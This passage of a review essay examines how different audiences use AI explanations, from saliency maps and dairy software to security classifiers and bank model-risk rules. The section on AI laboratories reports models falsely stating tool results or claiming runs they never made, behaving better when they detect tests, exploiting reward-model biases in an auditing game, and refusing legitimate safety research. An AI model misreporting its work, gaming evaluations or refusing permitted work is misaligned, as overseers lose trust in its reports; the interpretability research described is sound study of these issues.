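This is Bayes' rule. *P*(*c* | *x*) is the reader's belief before seeing the map, and the sum runs over all the answers under consideration. The remaining term depends on how similar the map is to *e*ᶜ, the map the reader would have drawn for class *c*:

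$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\bigl[-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}(e, e^{c}))\bigr]$$

The similarity is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they highlight entirely different areas. The constant λ determines how strongly differences count.

Two people can draw different conclusions from the same map. Suppose a classifier has learned that photographs with a watermark usually show dogs, and someone gives it a photograph of a cat with a watermark. The map divides the photograph into two regions, giving the animal a weight of 0.6 and the watermark 0.8. Two readers each start with a 20% belief that the classifier answered "dog", and λ is 10.

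The first reader, a user, knows nothing about the watermarks and would justify either answer by highlighting only the animal, which is the map (1, 0). Both maps have length 1, so the cosine similarity that Yang and colleagues use is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Because the similarity is the same for both answers, the reader's belief stays at 20%.

The second reader, a designer, knows about the watermarks in the training data. This reader would also justify "cat" with (1, 0), but would justify "dog" with the watermark, (0, 1). The similarities are 0.6 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog". The exponential terms are *e*⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 and *e*⁻² ≈ 0.135 (here *e* is the mathematical constant), and λ itself cancels out:

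$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.135}{0.2 \times 0.135 + 0.8 \times 0.018} \approx 0.65$$

The designer now thinks the classifier probably answered "dog". The user saw the same accurate map but learned nothing about the answer from it. If someone told the user about the watermarks, the user would reach the designer's conclusion, because the formula includes the reader's expectations and knowledge but not their role. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people have trouble using explanations to detect a shortcut they don't already suspect.

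Yang and colleagues tested their theory on 89 images, 59 of which the classifier had mislabelled. Participants chose which of two labels they thought the classifier had given each image. The analysis included 41 participants who saw only the image and 46 who also saw a saliency map. Other participants marked the regions they considered important for each label, which showed the researchers what maps people would draw themselves.

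Without a map, participants expected the classifier to be right 73% of the time. Maps improved their predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and made them slightly worse when it was right. The theory's predictions for each image had a correlation of 0.86 with participants' responses. Part of this agreement comes from participants' beliefs before they saw a map, which the researchers had measured directly, but the full theory predicted responses significantly better than those beliefs alone.

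The researchers averaged the drawings over many people, so they tested the theory on a typical reader, not on differences between readers. Applying it to designers and users, or to tables of network features, is an extrapolation. The theory also covers only predicting the classifier's answer, not deciding what to do about it.

### What software providers expect farmers to want

If software companies design explanations for themselves, as Miller and colleagues suspect researchers do, what designers know also affects which explanations users get. Girmay and Möhrle (2025), in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, compared what dairy farmers thought of four explanations with what software providers expected them to think. The explanations came from an imaginary program that warns farmers when a cow may have mastitis, an infection of the udder. They were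 a short text, a set of rules that checked whether each measurement was in the healthy range, a comparison with the rest of the herd, and a chart of the cow's measurements over time.

In an earlier survey, 14 farmers had rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensible each explanation was and how far they would trust a system that used it. Girmay and Möhrle then asked 13 people who worked for software providers how they thought farmers would respond. The table gives the median ratings:

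| Explanation | Comprehensibility: farmers | Comprehensibility: providers' guess | Trust: farmers | Trust: providers' guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rules | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Herd comparison | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Chart over time | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The providers underestimated how well farmers would understand the chart and greatly overestimated how much they would trust it. Six of the 13 thought the rules would suit farmers best, and only three chose the chart, the farmers' favourite. Girmay and Möhrle suggest that people who work with code may find rules especially intuitive. Two providers praised the rules for being easy to implement, which matters more to a provider than to a farmer.

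Some of the providers' reasons suggest that knowledge of farming influenced their choices. One provider who chose the chart explained that certain cows always have slightly high values, so the trend matters more than any single measurement. Most of the farmers similarly valued the chart because it shows changes in an individual animal.

With so few participants, the medians could easily have come out differently. Oddly, the farmers' favourite explanation also had their lowest trust rating, and Girmay and Möhrle could not find out why. The providers were guessing what farmers wanted, so the study does not show which explanations the providers would have wanted for their own work. It does give software companies a good reason to ask farmers before choosing an explanation for them.

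### Builders and end users of generative AI

For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey, asking 400 people in several parts of the world what transparency they wanted for themselves from generative AI. The respondents were 250 end users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. The survey listed 13 transparency features, which covered much more than explanations of single outputs. They included sources, confidence indicators, plain-language explanations, information about training data, and independent audits.

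The groups largely agreed on what mattered. All three most often chose accuracy and privacy as the things they cared about when using AI tools, and protecting privacy was among the top two aims of transparency for each group. There were some differences. End users cared more about accuracy than the others did, while builders cared more than end users about understanding how a system works. But when it came to what they were getting, the groups were far apart:

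| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current transparency reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average importance of the 13 features (0–100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who say a feature is available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

System cards are documents in which companies describe how a system works and what its limits are. End users who knew about them found them less useful than builders did.

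Smith and colleagues see the difference in availability as a sign of power, because builders have more influence over which features companies develop. That may be part of the reason, but the survey asked people about AI tools they used themselves, so the builders were answering as users, perhaps often of the same products as everyone else. A published system card is available to all of them, but someone who has never heard of it will not find it. Much of the difference could therefore come from knowledge. Researchers could separate the effects of power and knowledge by comparing builders with end users who know as much about AI.

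The survey weakens the claim that people in different roles want fundamentally different things from AI, but it is weaker evidence that they need the same explanations. Almost everyone wants accurate answers and privacy, and every group rated every feature's importance at about 4 or more out of 5 on average, so differences between groups would be hard to see. A builder and an end user can also both want accuracy but need different information to check it.

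Smith and colleagues learned more when they limited people to three features for a particular situation. Everyone first received the same low-stakes example, and all three groups most often chose sources, explanations and confidence indicators. Each group then received a more serious example designed for its role. When end users imagined asking a chatbot about their health, the share who wanted to know the system's limits rose from 12% to 44%. When builders had to choose between AI models, the share who picked at least one governance feature, such as an audit or training data information, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers had to judge a chatbot's answer about policy and did not shift towards governance features, perhaps because they were still doing a user's task.

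The same people thus wanted different information when their task changed, although their role and knowledge stayed the same. This supports classification by goal, at least for what an explanation should contain. But only builders received the example about choosing a model, so the survey can't show whether end users would also ask for audits if they had to make that choice.

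## When the same person or team builds and uses the model

Some people need both kinds of explanation because they do both jobs. For example, the engineer who trained the botnet detector might also handle its alerts. When it flags the harmless flow described earlier, the engineer can trace the false alarm to the training data and start fixing the problem.

The engineer who both builds and uses the model has knowledge, abilities and responsibilities that are usually split between a designer and an analyst. They know where the training data came from, can run the model on altered inputs or look inside it, and can change the data or code and retrain it. They are also responsible for both the model's errors and what happens to the machines it flags, which gives them a reason to spend an afternoon on a false alarm that an analyst would close in a minute.

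### From a Russian answer to faulty training data

While Anthropic was training its language model Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how they traced the problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One message came from a distressed person who was drinking vodka at night while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne, which suggests that the mention of vodka was not the cause.

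They then examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each word, with a tool that describes them in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on its pre-release checks, covers the same investigation. The tool's description at the word "next", well before the vodka, already included the phrase "the text opens with Russian". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would later switch to and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

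This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data and mistakenly left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues end their account there. To complete the cycle, the team would have to repair or delete the faulty pairs, retrain the model, and check whether the same messages now get English answers. This would also test the explanation properly, because a very large training set contains many oddities and a match could be a coincidence. Nadeem and colleagues did retrain the botnet detector without the start time and source port.

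Several steps in this cycle need no communication when one person or a close team does them all:

- Whoever notices the odd answer can run the explanation tool on it, without having to convince anyone that it is odd.
- The reader already knows the tool's habits, so nobody has to translate its output.
- The reader can test a suspicion at once by changing a word in the message.
- Nobody has to request the training data or guess what it contains.
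- Whoever retrains the model still has the messages that went wrong and can try them again.

Even in a laboratory, one person rarely does everything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thank separate teams for training the models they studied, so someone presumably had to tell those teams about the faulty pairs. But everyone worked for the same company, and the researchers who read the explanations could look at the training data themselves.

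### Detection rules and their authors

Many security departments also use hand-written rules, such as one that flags any file containing a certain sequence of bytes. Of the 18 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed, 14 used such rules, and one researcher estimated that they cover over 90% of detection in industry. These rules should be the clearest example of an interpretable model because, as one engineer explained, it is easy to trace an alert to the rule and condition that caused it.

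This works best for the rule's author. A manager said that when colleagues can't interpret an alert, they ask "Who wrote the signature?" (a signature is a rule of this kind) and look for that person to find out what it means. A researcher who wanted to know whether someone else's rule raised false alarms tested it on historical data, and called this "basically the same process" as checking a machine learning model.

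A rule contains conditions but not the reasons for them. Swartout found the same gap in the program that advised on digitalis. Suppose a rule flags web pages with a hidden frame unless the page is larger than 40 kilobytes. Any analyst can read both conditions, but perhaps only the rule's author knows that the size limit was added because the company's own newsletter kept triggering alerts, and that the newsletter stopped using hidden frames last year. Everyone else has to leave the exception in place or risk many false alerts.

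A model's readability therefore depends partly on who wrote it. The type of model determines whether people can follow its steps, but they also need to know what the steps are for. Mink and colleagues' evidence for this is a few remarks, and only two participants mentioned usability problems with rules, so the problem may be uncommon. An author's advantage can also fade as they forget why they added a condition. A comment beside each condition would give colleagues much of what the author knows.

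Nobody writes the conditions of a learned model. Nadeem and colleagues chose the data and settings for their nine-node tree, but the splits came from training, so the tree has no author who can explain why it splits on a particular port. The best substitute is someone who knows how the data was produced.

Rules and models are also repaired differently. One of the engineers Mink and colleagues interviewed said you can always add another clause to a rule, whereas correcting a model means collecting many examples of the case it gets wrong and retraining it. Someone who writes a rule may complete the whole cycle in a few minutes.

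### Laboratories that study their own models

AI laboratories are now the main place where the same organisation builds a model, builds tools to explain it and reads the results. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) mentions two obstacles for everyone else: the tools require a deep understanding of the model's internals and familiarity with specialised software, and companies often keep their most powerful models proprietary. Outside evaluators can examine these models only as far as the company allows.

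Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their tool a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation *h* and writes a short text *z* about it. The second receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training makes the average reconstruction error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

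Here *R*(*z*) is the second model's reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture. A pair that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. Their NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

If the second model can rebuild most of an activation from a text, the text must contain most of the activation's information. But the formula doesn't require the text to be true, and NLAs often make false claims about the passage the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a source that the passage never mentions. It got the general topic right, as NLAs usually do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the texts for themes, and they trust a detail more when it recurs over several neighbouring words.

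Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used tools like this mainly to investigate behaviour that ordinary tests had already found. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a program that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported that the program had returned 491.

The researchers first found features related to bugs and deception inside the model, which suggested that it might be trying to deceive the user. They then used a second method to trace how parts of the computation influenced the output. They found that the model had computed 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the program's output. Signs of deception appeared after the model had given the wrong report. Anthropic concludes that the model did not set out to deceive anyone but then recognised its report as misleading.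 Researchers who saw only the answer could not have told whether the model had intended to deceive.

Language models may behave better when they recognise a test, which would make the results of safety tests too favourable. In another check, Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations for a prompt that described a test and for a similar prompt that described an ordinary conversation. They subtracted one from the other and suppressed the resulting pattern while the model worked. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more often with misuse and harmful instructions. Suppressing three similar patterns had much smaller effects, and rates of blackmail and sabotage stayed near zero in separate tests.

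Anthropic infers that its tests may somewhat understate how readily the model helps with misuse. But it also considers another interpretation, that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. A user who saw only the model's answers could not run this experiment.

By September, language models were doing much of the reading. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a Claude model used an NLA to review conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged. It looked for places where the new model's internals differed from what the new model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

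In one conversation, the new model rewrote part of a game and reported that one version won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run anything. The NLA's text included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". The conversation alone showed that the report was false, but the NLA provided evidence that the model had represented it as false while writing it. Anthropic did not consider any of the findings a sign of significant misalignment. All the activations came from an early version of the model, so the analysis is weaker evidence about the version people use.

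These examples come from a single company, which also decided which ones to publish.

### When simpler methods did as well

Researchers can measure the value of such a tool with an auditing game, which *Would this change your answer?* describes as a prominent method. They train a model to have a hidden flaw and compare how well an investigator does with and without the tool.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that exploited the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because its training data included documents about an invented research paper in which reward models preferred such recipes. A second language model had to find out why it behaved this way. With an NLA, the second model could succeed without seeing any of the first model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible.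 Sparse autoencoders, an older kind of tool that breaks activations into separate features, did not reliably help under any conditions.

But when investigators could search the data from the first stage of training, which contained the documents about the invented paper, an ordinary search worked so well that the NLA added nothing. Investigators did worse when they also had the data from later stages, because they expected to find the cause there and mostly searched that data instead. Knowing which data to search therefore helped more than reading the model's internals. A laboratory's own staff are the most likely to know where to search, though they may share the investigators' mistaken expectation.

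*AuditBench* (2026) compared tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The best tools overall used only the models' inputs and outputs, although tools that examined the internals helped with some models. The researchers had to filter the output of the internal tools in several stages before AI investigators could use it. Even then, the investigators sometimes failed to use evidence that a tool had found.

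Sometimes reading what a model writes is enough. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than a grader that read the model's written reasoning. This was probably because they applied the NLA to only 50 positions in responses thousands of words long. The NLA was more useful elsewhere, finding such awareness in more than 5% of conversations on ten of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it in writing.

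Reading every word this way would take a lot of computation, since the NLA generates hundreds of words about each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and the conversations they audit are often long. So even the people who built an explanation tool can find it hard to deploy.

### Experts who build their own models

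People with little knowledge of machine learning can now build models too. On a no-code platform, a doctor or fraud analyst can upload a table, choose an algorithm from a menu and train a model. Mink and colleagues' participants similarly thought machine learning tools were easy to set up. Adapting one to a particular company was harder because it took expertise in both security and machine learning, and one developer said few people have both.

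In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of explanation to DashAI, an open-source no-code platform. The first plots how the prediction changes with one feature. The second ranks features by how much worse the model performs when their values are shuffled, and the third gives SHAP values for a single prediction. Ten machine learning novices and ten experts each spent about an hour on set tasks, which included training models and then producing and interpreting the explanations.

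At least 80% of the participants completed each explanation task. The SHAP task was the hardest. Novices tended to rate the explanations higher than experts did, especially for usefulness, accuracy and trust, but the overall difference was not quite statistically significant. Experts more often found the explanations incomplete or lacking in detail.

The novices' high accuracy ratings are hard to interpret because novices had little basis for judging whether a SHAP value was accurate. Abarca and colleagues also conclude that the explanations made participants more confident about when to rely on the model, but every participant saw explanations, so the study had no comparison group. None of the explanation tasks involved finding a fault in the data or improving the model, which a designer would need to do.

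People who build the model they use can change it and are responsible for what it does. Whether they also know the training data depends on where it came from. A doctor who uploads records from their own clinic may know that one nurse always rounds blood pressure to the nearest ten. An outside engineer, or a doctor using a public dataset, would have to discover that kind of habit.

Many would still lack the designer's knowledge of how training goes wrong. Suppose a network analyst had built the botnet detector on such a platform. The analyst would probably have wondered why the source port ranked so high. The problem with the start time would be easier to miss, because recognising that shortcut takes some knowledge of how decision trees treat dates later than those in the training data.

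AI coding agents, which write and run programs on request, remove even more of the work. An agent asked to train a model may choose how to fill in missing values or which records to leave out. If it replaces missing ages with the average of 38, the resulting spike at 38 will puzzle the person who requested the model as much as it would puzzle a stranger. That person has the code and can ask the agent about it, but first has to realise that there is something to ask. It would help if the agent kept a list of such decisions.

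Researchers could extend Abarca and colleagues' study to test this. They could plant a fault in the data, let some novices build the model themselves and give others the finished model, and see who finds and repairs the fault.

### Tools tested by their makers

A tool that works for the team that built it may not work for other people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have learned to look for recurring themes in an NLA's text and to discount names and quotations. A newcomer might believe the invented details, because they appear in the same confident prose as the rest. The researchers interpreted the text themselves in the case studies, and a language model did so in the auditing game, so neither shows how well other people would do. But outsiders can try the tool, because Anthropic has released the code and several NLAs for open models.

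Makers also influence how others judge their tool. In the auditing game, a language model graded the investigators' reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought an earlier version of the grading instructions gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, the kind NLAs provide, so they added a clause. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with them. The change is reasonable and they report it openly, but people with no stake in the tool might have set a different standard.

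An explanation can also sound right because the tool's makers taught it what to expect. Before the main training, the NLA learned from texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model might be thinking as it read a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. If an NLA's text matches what researchers would guess, these examples may be part of the reason.

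People are also less likely to question an explanation that fits what they already believe, as data scientists in a study by Kaur and colleagues showed when they accepted faulty charts. When Claude models refused to help with legitimate safety research, Anthropic's researchers suspected the cause was that the requests resembled attempts at misuse. They found features related to harm and deception inside Claude Opus 4.6 and took this as support for their explanation. That explanation may well be correct, but they had less reason to look for a competing one than they did in the arithmetic test, where the first signs pointed to deception.

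Researchers could check for this by secretly replacing some of the NLA's texts with texts from other conversations. If the people who built the tool found the wrong texts just as convincing, they would be learning little about the model from its explanations.

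## When designers and users work in different departments

When a company has a separate model team, an analyst who notices something odd in an explanation has to report it to another department and hope someone there has time to investigate. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) tried out an explanation tool with a working security team divided this way.

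### An explanation display in live security work

The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked with 11 analysts who took turns leading the response to incidents. A classifier examined PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) and labelled each one malicious, benign or uncertain. Analysts decided which alerts needed further investigation and promoted those to "events". Most of the analysts had no role in maintaining the classifier.

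The classifier's verdict appeared in the incident tracking system, where the analysts did most of their work. To see an explanation, they had to switch to a second program, which scans files, and expand a menu. The menu showed the ten features that most influenced the verdict, as calculated with a version of SHAP for decision trees. Red bars marked features that pointed to malware, and green bars those that pointed to a harmless file. The researchers hoped this display would help analysts decide which part of a file to check first. It replaced an older one that was harder to use quickly.

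The organisation had written both programs itself, so the researchers could add code that recorded every click on the display. They took the rest of their data from records the tracking system already kept, and never had to interrupt an analyst. The logs cover 36 days before the new display and 43 days after. Analysts promoted 17 of the 2,834 alerts in that time, and the published analysis concerns those 17.

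| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted events | 9 | 8 |
| Events for which someone opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Average time those two events stayed open | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |
| Events in which the analyst agreed with the classifier | 9 | 6 |

The 724-minute average means very little because it covers only two events, one open for 52 minutes and the other for nearly a day. The researchers also sent the analysts 16 questions about trust and satisfaction, but only one person answered them.

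The display only partly passes the first test of a deployable tool, that it can run where its users work. It ran on the analysts' own systems, but outside the program they used most. It did poorly on the second test. Even after a day of training, analysts opened it for a quarter of the events, about as often as the old display was opened. The trial can't show whether the display passes the third test, improving decisions. Nyre-Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but their logs record only whether analysts agreed with the classifier, which could itself be wrong.

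Even the finding about use is uncertain. Analysts opened an explanation in two of eight events, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 65% for the true rate. The analysis also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote. Explanations might be most useful for quickly dismissing harmless alerts, but the paper doesn't report how often analysts opened them for that purpose.

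### Why analysts left the explanations closed

After the change, the log lists only one event for which nobody opened the scanning program. Analysts apparently had it open for the other seven, but they expanded the explanation only twice. The display's location in a closed menu in a second program is the most obvious cause, but it may not be the only one.

Some analysts had missed the training and said that was why they didn't use the display. That may well be true of them, but it doesn't explain why the team opened the older display just as rarely.

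Nyre-Yu and colleagues also suspect that the analysts already trusted the classifier and saw no need to check its reasons. Analysts agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 events with a definite verdict. However, an analyst who ignored the classifier and reached the same conclusion by examining the file would leave the same record. The classifier had labelled 11 of the 17 files benign, and the analysts investigated them anyway, so they weren't simply accepting its labels.

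A more convincing reason is that checking the classifier was not part of the analysts' job. Other tools automatically handled easily recognised malware, so analysts often received files on which several detectors disagreed. Working out why one detector classified a file as it did takes time, and an analyst may settle the matter sooner by examining the file itself. The researchers had assumed that understanding the reasons for the model's output would help analysts sort alerts, but after seeing the results they called this "a false premise". They did not test that conclusion separately.

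The trial shows that a team can install a standard explanation method for users in another department, train them, and still see little use of it. It can't show that the division between departments caused the low use, because the analysts were separate from the model's maintainers both before and after the change, and no comparison team had the same people doing both jobs. An engineer who had built the classifier might also have left the menu closed when sorting alerts under time pressure.

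### What the classifier's maintainers wanted

After the trial, the researchers interviewed three people who worked on the classifier. One had played a major part in creating it, another was a former analyst who helped make it more usable for analysts, and the third retrained it every few weeks or more often. To improve the classifier, they look for wrong predictions and unusual cases, check whether each file is really malicious, and decide whether to add it to the training data. They need to know why the model made a mistake, but the analysts usually don't need to.

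The maintainers saw several uses for the display, such as checking whether the model needed new features. But all three wanted a confidence score, because they found it hard to judge a prediction without one. They also pointed out that analysts might not understand the feature names, and asked for other changes to the content.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that the two groups need different information. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the researchers logged what the analysts did but asked the maintainers what they thought. People often like an explanation when someone describes it to them, as did most of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed. If the researchers had also interviewed the analysts and logged the maintainers' activity, they might have found that the analysts praised the display too and that the maintainers seldom opened it.

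Dividing the work may also let the model's mistakes into its training data. In the interviews, the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict from the model and the maintainer adds the file to the training data with that label, the next version of the classifier will learn the mistake as if a person had confirmed it. The maintainers sometimes repeat an analyst's investigation, which should catch some of these errors.

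### Explanations that stay with the engineers

In many organisations, only the engineering team saw explanations. Bhatt and colleagues drew on interviews with about 50 people at some 30 organisations, made up of the thirty or so people mentioned earlier and about twenty data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. Where organisations used explanations, the most common readers were machine learning engineers, who mainly wanted to check a model before release.

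The interviewees gave several reasons for this. Explanations often conflicted with experts in the field, whose judgement organisations treated as the truth. Some organisations therefore had an expert check explanations before users saw them. Some of the conflicts arose because the model had learned a spurious correlation. An engineer can use an explanation that reveals this to repair the model, but it is awkward to show to anyone else. Some organisations also worried that explanations would reveal private information from the training data.

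Speed was another obstacle for one insurer that wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced the price of their policy. The calculation took too long. When the insurer let it finish, many of the influential drivers were outliers who affected everyone's price, so they didn't help explain any particular customer's premium.

Organisations often hadn't decided what they wanted an explanation for. One research scientist said senior managers had strongly encouraged explainability, and some organisations came to treat it as a formality.

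In three of the eight selected uses that Bhatt and colleagues list, however, the readers were loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators. One company that supplied explanations to lenders had risk analysts review Shapley values before a model went into use. Afterwards, the lenders' decision-makers could see the explanations, but the loan applicants, who were the paper's "end users" in this case, could not. The study is therefore better evidence that organisations withheld explanations from affected people than that they withheld them from colleagues in other departments.

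It also has little direct information about those colleagues. About half of the interviewees whose organisations used explanations were engineers or research scientists, a third were executives, and the rest were professors. Engineers may not know how often a loan officer reads an explanation. The paper appeared in January 2020, so it covers the first few years of LIME and SHAP and may not describe current practice.

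### Interpretation as shared work

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) describes much more contact between departments. Hong and her colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and grouped the people who work with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders develop the model, and consumers, often in the same company, use its output. Breakers are people outside the building team who look for faults, including domain experts, product managers, and auditors who check that the model is legal.

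People in different departments explain models to one another throughout a project. Before training a model, data scientists and compliance staff at one bank wrote a document explaining what each feature meant and why using it would not break the law. A doctor described meetings, held about every three weeks, where clinicians commented on the latest version of a model. One engineer told the researchers that interpretability concerns "communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model".

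On this view, a SHAP chart is something to discuss in a meeting. The loan officer can ask what a feature means, and the builder may learn that the feature makes no sense. An analyst reading the same chart alone has no one to ask. This may partly explain why explanations seem useful to model developers but much less useful in experiments where people read them alone.

These conversations can go wrong because builders find it hard to see what their colleagues don't know, a problem several interviewees called the "curse of knowledge". Many interviewees also used explanations to persuade other departments to trust a model. One data scientist in finance spent years winning the trust of auditors and compliance staff, and then had more freedom to choose which types of model to use. If the trust is deserved, this saves everyone time. But a builder who needs approval has a reason to choose reassuring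 explanations, and the audience may not know enough to ask for others.

Seventeen of the 22 people Hong and colleagues interviewed built models, as data scientists or machine learning engineers. The researchers acknowledge that they did not hear from every role they describe, and a loan officer might remember the same meetings differently.

### Managers who choose a system and staff who use it

Users can also have different roles. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes strategic decision-makers, who choose a system and set its goals, from practical decision-makers, who handle individual cases. In the paper's example, an employment service uses a program to predict each job seeker's chances of finding work and recommend support, such as a training course. Senior officials choose the program, and caseworkers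 in each region accept or change its recommendations.

The officials can pick the wrong program if they ignore what the caseworkers will do. Suppose that program A would get 60 of every 100 job seekers into work if caseworkers followed all its recommendations, and program B would get 58. Caseworkers may change ten recommendations in every 100. At worst, those changes would reduce placements by six with A and by one with B. A looks better in a test without caseworkers, but in practice it could place only 54 job seekers, while B would place at least 57.

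Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that cautious officials choose the program with the best worst case:

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A}\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi(A)} F(\pi)$$

Here Π(*A*) contains all the ways caseworkers might treat job seekers if they have program *A*, and *F* measures how well the results meet the officials' goals. In the example, the rule selects B. The rule is pessimistic because caseworkers have information about people that the program lacks, and their changes may improve the results.

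The two groups therefore need different explanations. Officials need to know how caseworkers are likely to respond to the program, which feature attributions cannot show. Caseworkers need to know the officials' goals as well as the reasons for a recommendation. If they think the only goal is to get as many people as possible into work, they may refuse a course to someone the officials wanted to encourage to gain qualifications.

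Tschiatschek and colleagues support this with theory and an experiment on a standard dataset, in which even a limited number of changes had a large effect. They did not observe an employment office, but the security trial had a similar division, where researchers decided to add the display and analysts decided whether to open it.

### Banks that separate the roles on purpose

Banks have long treated the separation of roles as a safeguard. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) for US banks. Under this guidance, the business unit that uses a model is accountable for it. Risk-control staff arrange an independent check, called validation, and can restrict the model's use. Internal auditors examine whether this arrangement works.

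Under the 2011 guidance, validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes validation. They also need enough technical knowledge to find faults and enough influence to have them corrected. Validators are therefore another audience for explanations, with much of a designer's expertise but no firsthand knowledge of how the model was developed. So the guidance calls for documentation that someone unfamiliar with a model can understand.

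The Federal Reserve and OCC valued users' criticism but did not want banks to depend on it, warning that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees described a similar incentive at a bank. When the bank's model refused a loan, the sales representatives were often even keener than the customer to know why, because they wanted to grant more loans. A bank that relied on their complaints would hear a lot about good customers the model had refused but very little about bad risks it had accepted.

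The 2011 guidance also recommended that banks track overrides, the cases in which users overrule a model, and check how they turn out. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. Designers can learn from these records even if users never look at an explanation.

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance still recommends criticism by independent experts and input from users during development. But it omits the general rule that validators should not be developers or users, and the quality of validation now depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". It also omits the passages on biased criticism from users and on tracking overrides. SR 11-7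 already allowed developers and users to do some validation work if an independent party reviewed it, so the difference is smaller than it may seem.

In their guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other regulators now mention interpretability measures as one practical way to check a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. This gives validators a reason to use explanation methods. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of the law.

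The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. A bank's credit model may therefore fall under it while a language model that explains the credit model's scores to staff does not. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, announced that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

Both versions are based on the regulators' experience of supervising banks, and neither contains data on whether separating the roles produces better models. There is still a good argument for some separation, because people who build a model tend to accept its assumptions, while an independent validator with time and authority has more reason to question them.

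### Go-betweens

Organisations that keep the roles apart can appoint a go-between who understands both. The former analyst on the classifier's team had this job. A go-between can tell the maintainers that a feature name means nothing to analysts, and can tell the analysts which kinds of file the model handles badly. But the team's analysts still seldom opened the explanations, so having a go-between is evidently not enough. Nyre-Yu and colleagues don't report whether the former analyst had any say in the display's design or location.

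Paterakis and colleagues propose a language model agent as the go-between. It would have access to the data, the analysis set-up and the model's test results, and adapt its answers to data scientists, data analysts or experts in the field. The team has compiled 112 questions that these groups might ask. Unlike a fixed chart, an agent that can run code could answer a follow-up question by testing what happens when an input changes.

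Such an agent could save the designers from answering many routine questions. But language models sometimes misstate SHAP values when describing them, and a user in another department would have trouble noticing. The agent also couldn't replace the former analyst's knowledge of how colleagues work unless someone wrote it down.

### Joint design

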